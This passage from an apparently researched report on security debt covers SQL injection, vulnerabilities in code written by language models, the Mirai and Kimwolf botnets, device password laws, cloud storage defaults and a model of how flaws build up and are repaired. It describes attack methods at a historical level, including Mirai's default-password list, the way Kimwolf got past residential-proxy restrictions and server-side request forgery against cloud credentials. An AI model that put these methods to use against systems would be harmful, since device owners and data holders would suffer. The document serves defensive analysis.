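Defenders of the economic argument can reply that Heartland did not bear the whole cost. It recovered tens of millions of dollars from insurers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heartland Payment Systems*, and the courts dismissed a lawsuit by its shareholders. The losses also came long after someone had saved a few minutes on a web form, and a manager who expects to leave within eight years has little reason to worry about them.

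A stronger objection is that a company can't respond to an incentive to fix a flaw it doesn't know about. Heartland had internal and external audits every year. Assessors certified several times that the company met the card industry's security standard while the flaw was there, and after the breach, specialist investigators needed six weeks to find the cause. Carr had an interest in presenting his company as careful, but the audits did miss the flaw. Larger penalties would not have helped much unless they had also led to better audits.

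The economic argument has another weakness for new code. A placeholder takes about as much typing as a joined string, so a programmer who knows both methods gains almost nothing by choosing the unsafe one. The argument is more convincing for old code, where a company has to pay people to find, rewrite and retest thousands of queries for a product that looks no different afterwards.

### Cheap attacks

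An attacker no longer needs to know much about SQL. sqlmap, a free program, sends test strings to a web page, looks for signs of a flaw in the responses and can copy the contents of the database. The TalkTalk attackers used it to find the vulnerable pages. The people police arrested included one boy of 15 and two of 16. Unruh and colleagues used an ordinary PC and a home broadband connection to test whether one person with modest means could find flaws across tens of thousands of projects.

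Such tools made neglected websites worth attacking. A skilled criminal might not spend a day on a small shop's site, but a few minutes of computer time costs almost nothing. Still, this is the weakest of the six explanations for why the flaws survived, because owners can run sqlmap on their own sites as easily as attackers can, and a breach often leads to a repair that would not otherwise have happened. The tools help attackers more than owners mainly when an owner doesn't look for flaws, as at TalkTalk.

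### SQL injection in AI-written code

If programmers wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection because they learned from bad examples, better examples should make such code less common. Many programmers now get their code from language models, which were trained partly on the same old tutorials and forum answers. Studies from 2025 and 2026 conflict on whether AI-written code is safer overall, but the few results on SQL injection are more encouraging.

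Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, compared answers on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow with code from nine open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. For database queries, 50% of the human answers and 88% of the models' answers used parameters. Joined strings appeared in 12% of the human answers and in none from the models. (The remaining answers mostly did neither, so they are not necessarily unsafe.)

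This comparison includes at most 16 human-written answers, which Rashidi found with automatic pattern checks that can misread code. Many highly rated forum answers are also old, so the gap may partly reflect changes in programming habits since then, and a programmer in 2026 might do better than the people who wrote them.

The same models did worse on a similar problem. When the task was to run an operating system command with a user's input, 42% of their answers (five of 12) took the dangerous route of passing it through the system's command interpreter, compared with 14% of the human answers (one of seven). These samples are again tiny. Rashidi concludes that models do well where the safe choice is a well-known library feature, but lose their advantage over people where the programmer has to anticipate a threat that the request doesn't mention. After two decades of advice, parameterised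 queries are a well-known feature of this kind.

Language models still write code with SQL injection flaws. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examined real ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. It found 970 that contained SQL-related code and flagged 61 cases of possible SQL injection. The paper puts the rate at 3.93%, although 61 out of 970 is 6.3%; the lower figure may be a share of code snippets, since one conversation can contain several. Most of the flagged cases were Python code that ran raw SQL through the SQLAlchemy library. The study flagged code that matched a rule, which does not prove that an attacker could exploit it. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) also reports SQL injection in code from language models, and found that their queries were generally safer in JavaScript than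 in Python.

In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) gave a tougher test to newer coding agents, which build complete applications by themselves. He had Claude Code and Codex build 400 small and medium-sized web applications from 100 specifications. Half of the prompts included a paragraph of security requirements that began by asking for best practice and parameterised queries. He then scanned the code and attacked the running applications with several tools, including sqlmap.

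All 699 high-severity findings came from analyzing the code or its list of outside packages, and none came from the live attacks. A working SQL injection would normally count as severe, so sqlmap probably found few or none, even in the applications whose prompts did not mention security. But Andročec does not report SQL injection separately, and some of the simplest applications had no database to attack. He also had no human-written applications for comparison.

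According to *What is the Difference Between Me and You* (2026), benchmark studies of the security of AI-written code typically have no matching human code. The studies that do compare the two disagree about which has more flaws overall. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports more vulnerable code from AI than from humans, by about 5,000 samples in Python and 18,000 in Java. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports fewer warnings per thousand lines for AI code (10.04) than for human code (13.56), and about the same rate of high-risk warnings for both. The 2025 study used older models, which may explain some of the difference. Neither result is specific to SQL injection.

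Agents may do less well when they change an existing program, as much real software work requires. In one example from *A.S.E* (2025), models had to complete a database search inside a real project. One answer used parameters, another worked but built its query by joining strings, and a third could not be merged into the project at all. Andročec cites a larger test, SusVibes, with 186 requests for new features in open-source projects. Only 11.8% of the strongest agent's solutions were secure, counting all kinds of weakness, and hints about the vulnerability did not solve the problem. To find out whether agents write less SQL injection than people do, researchers would have to give current agents and professional programmers the same changes to make in the same old code, and then attack the results.

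## Why did connected devices stay insecure, and did rules on passwords help?

Many makers of cheap cameras, video recorders and home routers used to give every unit of a product the same factory password. This flaw is even simpler than SQL injection, because anyone who has read the manual for one camera can log in to all the others. The maker can easily fix it by giving each unit its own password or having the owner choose one before the device will work. Governments eventually passed laws against shared passwords, so connected devices are a useful test of whether regulation can remove a flaw that costs little to fix.

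### How 62 logins opened hundreds of thousands of devices

The Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices that its operators controlled remotely, appeared in August 2016. The operators used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which send a target so much traffic that it stops responding. On 21 September they flooded the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. A month later, an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter.

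*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructed the botnet's first seven months. An infected device sent short messages to random internet addresses to find machines that answered on Telnet, an old system for typing commands into a remote computer. When one answered, Mirai tried ten username and password pairs chosen at random from a list of 62. If a pair worked, a separate program logged in with it and installed Mirai, and the newly infected device began scanning too.

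The 62 pairs contained only 46 different passwords. Some were generic, like `password` and `12345`. Others were specific to certain products, such as `xc3511` for a type of Chinese video recorder and `vizxv` for Dahua cameras. Mirai's source code became public on 30 September 2016, and other criminals then added more passwords. The researchers found 371 passwords across 1,028 samples of Mirai and its variants.

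Researchers counted Mirai's scans because they could not see the infected devices directly. Merit Network, an American network operator, recorded all traffic arriving at 4.7 million internet addresses. Mirai chose its targets at random, so some of its messages reached those addresses. They were recognisable because of a shortcut in the code: a connection request normally carries a random 32-bit number, but Mirai used the target's address instead. Of the 370 billion messages Merit recorded, 116.2 billion matched this pattern, compared with about 86 expected by chance.

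These messages came from 55.4 million addresses but far fewer devices, because internet providers often give a customer a new address. The researchers therefore counted only the addresses that were scanning at the start of each hour. By this measure, Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours and held between 200,000 and 300,000 in September. It reached 600,000 in late November, then shrank to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

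The 600,000 peak followed the release of a variant that attacked home routers through a flaw in their remote management software, so it does not count only devices with factory passwords. The figure of 200,000 to 300,000 is a better guide to how many devices were infected using the original list of passwords.

To find out who had made the devices, Antonakakis and colleagues used Censys, a service that scans the internet and stores the identifying text that machines send back. They could name a type, model or maker in only 31.5% of cases. Most of the devices they could identify were cameras, video recorders and routers, and the most common makers were Dahua, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco, ZyXEL and MikroTik. This ranking overrepresents makers whose products are easy to identify, but it shows that large, well-known companies had the problem too.

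### Why the devices stayed vulnerable

The flaw was public before Mirai. In *The Short Life of a Vulnerable DVR Connected to the Internet*, Ullrich (2016) recalled that more than two years earlier, he and his colleagues had reported on hijacked video recorders with an open Telnet service and a trivial default password. They had also approached the manufacturer.

Owners could remove Mirai by restarting the device, but the password stayed the same. In a later test, the SANS Internet Storm Center left a recorder with the password `xc3511` connected to the internet for just under 46 hours, and 1,254 different addresses logged in with that password, or about one every two minutes. An infected recorder might therefore have stayed clean for only a few minutes after a restart.

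The number of infected devices can therefore fall while the security debt stays the same. This probably happened with Mirai in the winter of 2016–17. Much of the decline was in a few networks, and Telefónica Colombia alone went from about 39,000 infected devices to fewer than 600. Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that some network operators took action. An operator can block Telnet traffic for all its customers in an afternoon, but the customers' cameras will still have their old passwords.

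Few owners had any reason to act. A hijacked camera still records, and most infected devices scanned at less than 250 bytes per second, too little to slow a home connection. A company with a SQL injection flaw usually loses some of its own records in a breach, but the owner of a hijacked camera loses almost nothing. The damage falls on a stranger who may live on another continent. When Mirai attacked Krebs, 41.5% of the infected devices were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, while half of the targets in the following months were in the United States.

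Owners who wanted to fix their devices often couldn't, because many cameras and recorders, unlike phones and laptops, had no way to download updates automatically. The makers had no way to warn customers either, since a camera has no screen for messages and its buyer may never have given anyone an email address.

Deutsche Telekom's routers show how much difference automatic updates make. The November variant of Mirai attacked the routers through their remote management system, and the company soon repaired them with automatic updates that required little effort from customers. Antonakakis and colleagues think this best explains why the number of infections fell again. But remote management is also a risk, because the attackers got in through it.

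Even a maker that provides updates eventually stops or goes out of business. Its cameras keep working, so their owners have no reason to replace them. A camera sold with a shared password in 2016 can still be in use ten years later, which means that more secure new products only slowly reduce the number of insecure devices in use.

### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

Cloudflare, which sells protection against DDoS attacks, has published the sizes of the largest attacks it blocked. Its *Aisuru botnet* (2025) puts the world record at 4.2 terabits (4,200 gigabits) per second in October 2024 and 29.7 terabits per second a year later. According to its *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*, the record then rose to 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times the size of the attack on Krebs in 2016. Generating that much traffic would take about 147,000 typical American home connections running at full speed, by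 Cloudflare's conversion. The attack took place in November 2025 and lasted 35 seconds (The Hacker News, 2026).

Cloudflare attributed most of these attacks to Aisuru, a botnet of routers, cameras, video recorders and security appliances. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) estimates Aisuru's size at one to four million devices, while the company's December briefing gives about 500,000. Some of the attacks may have come from a second botnet, Kimwolf. Krebs on Security (2026), which Mirai had attacked, admits that it and other experts probably blamed Aisuru for some of Kimwolf's early activity.

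Attack size is a poor measure of how many insecure devices there are. Mirai had a few hundred thousand devices when it attacked Krebs, and Kimwolf had about two million at the end of 2025. The number of devices grew roughly tenfold, while attack traffic grew roughly fiftyfold. Faster home connections and more powerful devices probably explain much of the difference, although not every device takes part in every attack.

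On 19 March 2026, American authorities seized domains and servers used to control Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the people running them. The four botnets included more than three million devices in total, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The operation cut the devices off from their controllers but did not repair them.

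It is hard to tell how well this worked. Cloudflare (2026) blocked 130 attacks above one terabit per second in the first quarter of the year, which was mostly over before the operation, and 805 in the second. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter, which Cloudflare (2026) considers a possible result of the seizures. If so, the effect took more than three months to appear and came only after attacks had risen sixfold. Attacks that bounce traffic off other people's badly configured servers also surged in the spring. They need fewer hijacked devices and may account for part of the rise.

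Mirai's descendants are still active. In the third quarter of 2025, they launched almost 2% of the network-level attacks that Cloudflare recorded. In August 2026, Cloudflare classed 57 petabytes of traffic as Mirai, equal to about a fifth of the network-level attack traffic it blocked that quarter.

### Attacks that need no password

Kimwolf spread mainly through devices that had no password to guess. Two-thirds of the infected devices were unofficial Android TV boxes, which cost between $40 and $400 and are often advertised as giving free access to paid video services. Krebs on Security found them on sale under many obscure brand names at Amazon, Best Buy, Newegg and Walmart.

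Benjamin Brundage, founder of the security company Synthient, bought several of the most commonly infected models. Almost all had a factory testing tool, Android Debug Bridge, switched on. The tool lets engineers install software and change settings, and on these boxes it accepted commands from anyone on the same network without a login.

A home router normally blocks connections from outside, so an attacker first needs a way into the home network. Kimwolf's operators got in through residential proxies, services that rent out ordinary people's internet connections. A phone often becomes part of such a service because its owner installed a free game or other app with a hidden component. Traffic from the service's customers then passes through the phone and appears to come from the owner's home.

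The proxy companies blocked the address ranges that home networks use, to stop customers from reaching other devices in the home. Kimwolf's operators got around this by registering ordinary domain names and pointing them at the blocked addresses. They could then scan the home network for an open debugging tool and install their program with a few commands. A visitor with an infected phone could expose the TV box and digital photo frame in a house just by joining the Wi-Fi.

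Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* estimates with high confidence that Kimwolf infected more than two million devices. XLab, a Chinese security company, estimated 1.8 to 2 million. It had seen 2.7 million addresses but, like Antonakakis and colleagues, did not count each address as a separate device. IPIDEA, the largest of the proxy companies, said that it closed the gap in December 2025. Before that, Brundage had watched Kimwolf grow back from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days after an attempt to shut it down.

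Techzine notes that a campaign of very large attacks in December 2025 came from Android TVs, whereas Aisuru had relied on routers and other connected devices. One way Aisuru allegedly spread, according to Cloudflare, was through a compromised firmware supply chain, meaning that attackers got malicious code into the software a maker supplies for its devices. If so, even owners who installed every update could have been at risk.

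Krebs on Security (2026) describes Badbox 2.0, a large botnet that runs on malicious software already installed on many Android TV boxes when they are sold.

### Four sets of rules

California acted first with Senate Bill 327, which took effect on 1 January 2020 and requires makers of connected devices to include "reasonable" security features. If people can log in to a device from outside the local network, the maker can meet this standard by giving each unit a unique password or by making the user set a new one before first use. The law does not require updates or place any duty on shops that just resell devices, and only public lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce it.

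The United Kingdom's rules took effect on 29 April 2024 under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. Passwords must be unique to each product or chosen by the user, and unique passwords cannot simply count up, as in `camera001` and `camera002`. The maker must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long it will provide security updates. The Act sets no minimum period, so a company can comply by promising a very short one. Importers and retailers have duties too, and fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

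The European Union extended its rules for radio equipment on 1 August 2025, a year later than planned. Devices that connect to the internet wirelessly must not harm the network or misuse its resources, which addresses the damage that botnets do to strangers. Devices that handle personal data or money must protect them. The technical standards that most makers use to show compliance cover logins, secure updates and unnecessary open services. When the European Commission approved those standards, it excluded products that let users choose to have no password. Their makers must prove the products are safe in another way.

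The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader, covering most hardware and software products with a digital connection. It became law in December 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, since 11 September 2026 makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The reporting duty covers products already on the market as well as new ones.

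The Act's duties that would do most to prevent another Mirai begin on 11 December 2027. New products will then need secure default settings and free security updates, normally for at least five years. Products sold before that date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, so the Act will not require anyone to fix the devices already in use.

### What the password rules could change

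A unique password would have stopped Mirai's original method, but not the methods that came after it.

| Way in | Example | Would a unique password have stopped it? | Which rules address it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared factory password | Mirai's original list | Yes | All four |
| Flaw in the device's software | Mirai's router variant | No | Mainly the EU rules, through updates |
| Testing tool open to anyone on the network | Kimwolf | No | The EU rules, and possibly California's general duty |
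| Malicious software installed before sale | Badbox 2.0 | No | None reliably, if the seller is dishonest |

The third row is the hardest case for the password laws because the British requirement that passwords be unique, read literally, has no effect on a service that asks for no password. Antonakakis and colleagues partly anticipated this in 2017, when they called random default passwords a first step, expected attackers to move on to software flaws, and recommended that manufacturers close network services by default.

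The laws are also easier to enforce against companies like Dahua and Huawei, which have reputations to protect and sell in many countries. Such a maker may find it cheaper to sell one compliant version everywhere, so a law in California could make a camera in Brazil safer. The laws are harder to enforce against a TV box brand that exists for six months. Regulators would have to stop its products at the border or make the online marketplace responsible for them.

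The record attacks of 2025 don't show whether the password laws worked or failed. The largest botnets had ways to infect devices other than through passwords, and many of their devices were in countries with no such law. None of the botnet counts compares devices sold before a law took effect with devices sold after it, and a count of infections depends heavily on what criminals and police are doing that month.

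The most direct way to test whether makers complied would be to buy a sample of cheap cameras and routers every year, in places with and without a password law, and record how many have a shared password or an open service. To see whether the devices in people's homes had become safer, researchers could repeat the hourly count of scanning devices country by country and check whether infections through factory passwords fell faster in Britain after April 2024 than in similar countries without the rule. They would have to separate these infections from those through software flaws, as the November 2016 peak shows.

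## What happened to exposed cloud storage when providers changed the defaults?

Amazon and Microsoft both changed the defaults on their storage services to stop customers from accidentally leaving private data open to the internet, but each applied the new default only to new storage. Because a cloud provider runs the software itself, it could in principle change a setting for every customer on the same day, whereas a camera maker that stops using a shared password protects only the cameras it has yet to sell.

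Cloud storage leaks usually result from misconfiguration, in which the software works as designed but a customer's setting lets strangers read data or gives a program more access than it needs. IBM (2017) counted more than 1.3 billion records exposed by misconfigured servers in 2017 up to September. It counted 97 million exposed by SQL injection between 2011 and 2013, when that attack peaked. The 2017 total came from 24 incidents, so a few huge leaks may account for most of it.

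### Scanning for open buckets

Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets. Each bucket has a unique name that forms part of its web address. The owner can let anyone list, read or add files. According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, a post by Amazon's cloud business, new buckets have always been private by default, so a bucket becomes public only when a person or a script changes a setting. Owners often do this on purpose, for example to host a website's pictures.

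Amazon doesn't publish a list of buckets, so researchers have to find the names themselves. In early 2018, Continella, Polino and colleagues gathered almost 8.8 million candidate names for *There's a Hole in that Bucket!* (2018). They tried every combination of three or four characters, altered and joined dictionary words, and collected names from popular websites and from records of internet address lookups. Amazon's reply to each request showed whether the bucket existed and whether it would list its files. To test whether strangers could read the files, the researchers requested only the headers of 30 randomly chosen files in each bucket. They could test writing only by adding a file, so they added a short note to the owner about the problem.

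The researchers found 240,461 buckets. Of these, 14.2% let anyone list their files, 11.4% contained publicly readable files, and 2.7% let anyone add files. The figures in the paper's introduction are slightly lower. Writable buckets were the rarest but could do the most harm, because some websites load images or code from them. A national newspaper in South America kept two of its homepage images in a writable bucket, so anyone could have replaced them.

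A scan that guesses short, simple bucket names gives a skewed sample. *Stratosphere* (Cable, Gregory and colleagues, 2021) adapted password-cracking methods to learn how people name buckets, and combined the results with other sources to find 2.1 million buckets from Amazon, Google and Alibaba. About 173,000 of them publicly listed their files. That is roughly 8%, although the paper gives 13%. Of those public buckets, 10.6% held files whose names suggested sensitive contents, such as cryptographic keys or database backups, more than five times the share in the 2018 study. Buckets with such files or with dangerous permissions tended to have longer and more complicated names, which the earlier method rarely guessed.

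Even the larger sample probably contains too few buckets with random names, which some programs generate automatically, as *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) points out. We can't determine from either scan what share of all S3 buckets was open.

### Warnings and optional protection

Amazon first tried warning customers. In July 2017, after a leak that affected millions of Dow Jones customers, it emailed every account with a public bucket and encouraged the owners to review its contents, according to AusCERT, an Australian security organisation. In 2018 it introduced Block Public Access, a switch that overrides any setting that would make a bucket public. Customers could apply it to one bucket or their whole account.

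Cable and colleagues compared public buckets by the date when their owners had created or last updated them, measuring the share whose permissions let strangers add or delete files or change the permissions themselves. At Amazon, this share dipped for buckets dated 2017–18, around the time of Amazon's warnings and a new tool for detecting exposed data. It began to rise again within a year, despite the features launched in 2018. Google's share stayed fairly level. The researchers think the complexity of Amazon's permissions is a likely cause, since Amazon offered more than 100 and Google only 14.

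The rise is less certain than it looks because all the data come from one period of scanning. Owners of older buckets had more time to fix or delete them, so the old ones that remained could look safer even if people made mistakes at the same rate every year. The difference between Amazon and Google is harder to explain this way.

Cable and colleagues also measured the effect of individual warnings. Strangers had left warning files in 4,769 writable buckets. Buckets that received a warning in 2020 were 1.3 times as likely as comparable public buckets to become private or disappear within a month. Those with warnings from 2019 or earlier were up to seven times less likely to do so, presumably because the attentive owners had already acted. The researchers' own test buckets received unsolicited visits within a day, but Amazon took four months to warn the researchers that the buckets were open.

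### The default changes in 2023

Since 2018, Amazon had turned on the public-access block by default for buckets created through its website. Buckets created by code did not get it automatically until 2023, and many companies create most of their storage this way. According to AWS (2023), the new default began on 5 April and reached every region by 28 April. In its *Advanced Notice* (2022), AWS had told customers that the change would not affect existing buckets.

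New buckets were already private by default, and the 2023 change added a block on public access as a second safeguard. Someone who wants a public bucket must now remove the block before granting public access. If an old script tries only to grant access, Amazon rejects the request. This stops a careless mistake, but a programmer who sees the error can still look up the command that removes the block.

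The best-known figures come from Datadog, which monitors its customers' cloud systems and sells security products. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) reported that 2% of S3 buckets were public and that 36% of organisations using S3 had at least one public bucket. In 2023, after the defaults changed, Datadog found that 1.5% of buckets were public. A different mix of customers could explain the drop, because the 2022 survey covered just over 600 organisations and later ones covered thousands.

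Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that the share of buckets behind a block rose from 73% to 79% in a year, while the share of public buckets hardly moved, from 1.5% to 1.48%. Some arithmetic helps to explain this. If no bucket behind a block was public, then public buckets made up about 5.6% of the unprotected ones in 2023 and 7.0% in 2024:

```
2023:  1.50 / (100 - 73) = 5.6%
2024:  1.48 / (100 - 79) = 7.0%
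```

The extra protection therefore went mainly to buckets that were not public anyway. We should expect this from a default that covers only new buckets, most of which would have stayed private under the old rules too. The default may still prevent later mistakes, but a survey of public buckets cannot count the mistakes it prevents.

The share of public containers fell much further on Microsoft's Azure, from 5% to 2.6% by September 2024. Microsoft had begun blocking public access on new storage accounts after November 2023. Datadog takes such results as evidence that safe defaults are "extremely powerful". For the default alone to explain this fall, with old containers unchanged and every new one private, the total number of containers would have had to grow by about 92% in a year. Growth that fast is possible in cloud storage, but if it didn't happen, owners must have closed or deleted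 old containers, which the default did not make them do, or Datadog's mix of customers must have changed.

Comparing totals before and after a change cannot separate these explanations. Publicity about leaks and better scanning tools arrived in the same years, and many public buckets are public on purpose. A better test would include only buckets that hold private data, and compare those created by code in the months just before April 2023 with those created by code just after, when each group was the same age. Buckets created through Amazon's website could serve as a control group, since their default did not change that month.

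There is little data on current exposure. Datadog's *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reports that the use of public-access blocks was levelling off and that open storage was still leaking medical records and database backups. The November 2026 edition gives no figure for public buckets.

### MongoDB's two changes of default

MongoDB is a database program that many organisations install on their own or rented servers, so its maker could not change the settings of existing installations. By default, early versions accepted connections from any address and required no password. *NoSQL Breakdown*, an academic study of several similar databases, attributes many exposures to such defaults.

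A user reported the problem to MongoDB in February 2012. The company took a little over two years to change the setting, according to *It's the Data, Stupid!*, a post by Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. *How to secure MongoDB instances to avoid ransom attacks* (Fortuna, 2017) explains that, from version 2.6, MongoDB came with a configuration file that allowed connections only from the same computer. Only this file contained the protection, so anyone who started MongoDB without it, or kept an older one, still had an open database. The company also kept updating the older 2.4 series, and a release from April 2015 still accepted outside connections.

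Shodan counted nearly 30,000 MongoDB databases open without a password in July 2015. By December, Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* reported at least 35,000, and the most common version was 3.0.7, which had the safer default. Shodan suspected that people had changed the setting, or had upgraded MongoDB and kept their old configuration files.

People had a practical reason to change MongoDB's default of accepting only local connections, which prevented an ordinary use of the product. A website on one server cannot use a database on another unless the owner opens the database to the network, and MongoDB did not then require a password. Amazon's block on public buckets affects few customers because most have no need for a public bucket.

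The ransom attacks began on 20 December 2016. An attacker logged in to open databases, removed their contents and left a note demanding payment, and other groups soon copied the method. Attackers hit more than 33,000 databases within weeks, according to SecurityWeek's *MongoDB Tightens Security Amid New Database Attacks*. A scan in Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) found about 56,000 MongoDB servers on the internet, half of them held to ransom. *Hands Off my Database* (2019) traced 160 payments to the attackers, worth 26.35 bitcoins.

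After another wave of attacks in September 2017, MongoDB built the restriction into the program. From version 3.6, an owner has to turn on network access explicitly, according to the company's founder, Eliot Horowitz, in The Next Web's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017). The mass attacks came after the weaker change to the configuration file and before this stronger one. They show that the configuration file left tens of thousands of databases open, but they happened too early to test version 3.6. Shodan's counts don't show whether new installations had become safer either, because they leave out databases that were properly closed.

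### Slow upgrades at Elasticsearch

Elasticsearch, another database program, first set up strong login details by default in version 8.0, released in February 2022. Two and a half years later, only 7.6% of Elasticsearch servers on the internet ran version 8, according to *All your (data)base are belong to us* (van Liebergen, Gomez and colleagues, 2025).

The same study collected records of 60,427 ransomed database servers from May 2021 to April 2024. Two-thirds ran Elasticsearch, although scans find about a hundred times as many servers running MySQL, which has had safer defaults for longer. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to slow upgrades. Attacks were still increasing, with about 6,000 newly ransomed servers in March 2024, 60% more than a year earlier. When the researchers put MySQL databases with a blank administrator password online, attackers wiped them after 14 hours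 on average.

Slow upgrades may not be the whole explanation. The study found that 11% of the ransomed Elasticsearch servers ran versions with a safer installation procedure. If these were all version 8, that version made up a larger share of the victims than of all Elasticsearch servers. Some owners must have turned off or weakened the login, and van Liebergen and colleagues acknowledge that users' own settings are an important factor. For MySQL, 98% of the infections were on versions with a safer installation procedure.

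### Capital One and the credential service

In 2019 an attacker copied personal data about roughly 106 million people from the American bank Capital One. The attacker used credentials that belonged to one of the bank's machines to reach S3 buckets that were not public, so a block on public access would not have stopped the theft.

Every virtual machine rented from Amazon can contact an internal address called the instance metadata service, which gives programs on the machine temporary credentials for other cloud services, such as S3. Outsiders cannot reach this address, but a web application on the machine can. In an attack called server-side request forgery, the attacker submits this address to an application that expects the address of an ordinary picture or page, and the application fetches the credentials and returns them. The attacker can then use the credentials from any computer to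 read whatever the machine had permission to read. Datadog lists Capital One among the victims of this technique and quotes a letter in which Senator Ron Wyden told Amazon that experts had been warning about it for years.

Amazon released a second version of the service, IMDSv2, later in 2019. A program must first send a different type of request to get a token, then include the token when it asks for credentials. An attacker who controls only the address that the application fetches usually can't do either. But the old version kept working unless the customer turned it off, and Datadog's surveys show that customers were slow to do so.

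| Survey | Machines that accept only the new version | Amazon's latest change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7% | New version available since 2019 |
| 2023 | 21% | Default in some machine templates from late 2022 |
| 2024 | 32% | Customers can make it the default for a whole region |
| 2025 | About 50% | No further change reported |

Three years after the release, 93% of machines still accepted the old version. Adoption sped up once Amazon started building the new version into its templates, although publicity may have helped too. Among machines launched in the two weeks before the 2024 survey, 42% accepted only the new version, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Some of this gap may be due to differences between owners, since a company that leaves machines running for years may also neglect its other settings.

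Most of the remaining customers could have switched without trouble. In 2024, 70% of machines had used only the new version in the previous two weeks, more than twice the share that enforced it. But customers have to check whether their own machines still use the old version, and Datadog warns that some older programs need it. Datadog's *From detection to enforcement* says the migration is a lot of work for large organisations.

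### Permissions that no default can set correctly

The new credential service makes credentials harder to steal, but it does not limit what a thief can do with them. In 2024 Datadog found that 17.6% of its customers' Amazon machines had excessive access to data, such as permission to list and read every bucket in the account. On Google Cloud, a third of machines had sensitive permissions because they used a default account with broad access, down from 37% a year earlier.

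Google could give that default account fewer permissions, but no provider can choose the right permissions for every program. Amazon can assume that a new bucket should be private because nearly all of them should be, but it doesn't know whether a customer's billing program needs access to one bucket or 50. Datadog suggests that teams often grant overly broad permissions after repeated "access denied" errors, because doing so makes the errors stop.

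Old credentials add to the problem. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that the share of Amazon user accounts with an access key more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. These keys never expire, so a thief can use a stolen one until somebody deletes it.

Cloud AI services are now creating more of these keys. Microsoft's Azure generates long-lived keys automatically when a customer sets up its AI service, and 97% of the organisations using it leave them enabled. On Amazon's equivalent service, 17% of organisations use long-lived keys. The two figures are not strictly comparable because many of the Azure keys may never be used, although attackers can steal unused keys just as easily.

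## How can the growth and repayment of security debt be modelled?

A safer default usually protects only new cameras or storage buckets, while old ones keep their flaws until someone repairs or retires them. How fast the debt shrinks therefore depends on how fast new systems arrive and how fast old flaws disappear. A small model illustrates how these rates combine, using round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy and do not describe any real group of systems.

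### The equations

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D | New systems put into use per year | 100,000 |
| g | Growth rate of D | 0.3 |
| f | Flaws in each new system that lacks protection | 1 |
| c | Share of new systems with protection by default | 0.5 |
| r | Repair rate | 0.2 |
| k | Retirement rate | 0.1 |

The rates work like continuously compounded interest. A growth rate of 0.3 means about 35% more new systems each year, and a repair rate of 0.2 removes about 18% of flaws in a year.

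Let S be the security debt, the total number of flaws in use, and N the number of systems in use. Repair lowers S but not N, because a repaired system stays in use:

```
yearly change in S = f x D x (1 - c) - (r + k) x S
yearly change in N = D - k x N
```

If D grows steadily for long enough, S and N end up growing at the same rate g. Their yearly changes are then g × S and g × N, which gives:

```
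g x S = f x D x (1 - c) - (r + k) x S
    S = f x D x (1 - c) / (g + r + k)

g x N = D - k x N
    N = D / (g + k)

prevalence = S / N = f x (1 - c) x (g + k) / (g + r + k)
```

With the example numbers, prevalence is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.33, so the 250,000 systems in use contain about 83,000 flaws. Prevalence then stays at 0.33, but the number of flaws doubles every 2.3 years because the number of systems does.

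If nobody repairs anything, r is zero and prevalence equals f × (1 − c), the average for new systems. Retiring systems can't lower it, because that removes the system along with the flaw.

### Faster repair and safer defaults

Doubling the repair rate to 0.4 lowers long-run prevalence from 0.33 to 0.25. Raising the protected share of new systems from 50% to 95% lowers it to 0.033. The comparison is a little unfair because the second change cuts new flaws tenfold, while the first only doubles repair. But to lower prevalence to 0.033 through repair alone, the repair rate would have to be 5.6, which means fixing the average flaw in about 65 days instead of five years.

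At the start, new systems add 50,000 flaws a year, while repair and retirement remove 25,000. Doubling the repair rate raises removals to about 42,000, so the debt still grows. The better default cuts additions to 5,000 a year, so the debt starts to fall.

Prevalence takes time to reach its new level. Dividing S by N and working out the change gives:

```
yearly change in prevalence
    = f x (1 - c) x (g + k) - (g + r + k) x prevalence
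```

The gap between current and long-run prevalence therefore closes at the rate g + r + k. Its half-life is 0.693 divided by that rate, which is about 1.2 years under the new default. Growth closes the gap faster because new systems reduce the old ones' share of the total.

The wait is much longer for devices that nobody repairs. Suppose sales are steady (g = 0), owners never fix a shared password (r = 0), and devices last ten years on average (k = 0.1). If every new device has a unique password from now on, half of the devices in use will still have a shared one after 6.9 years, and about one in seven after 20 years. On these assumptions and with full compliance, the British password rule of April 2024 would bring the share down to half in spring 2031.

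### How counts rise while the flaw becomes rare

A better default can make a flaw rare without permanently reducing the number of flaws. In the example, this happens after the protected share rises to 95%:

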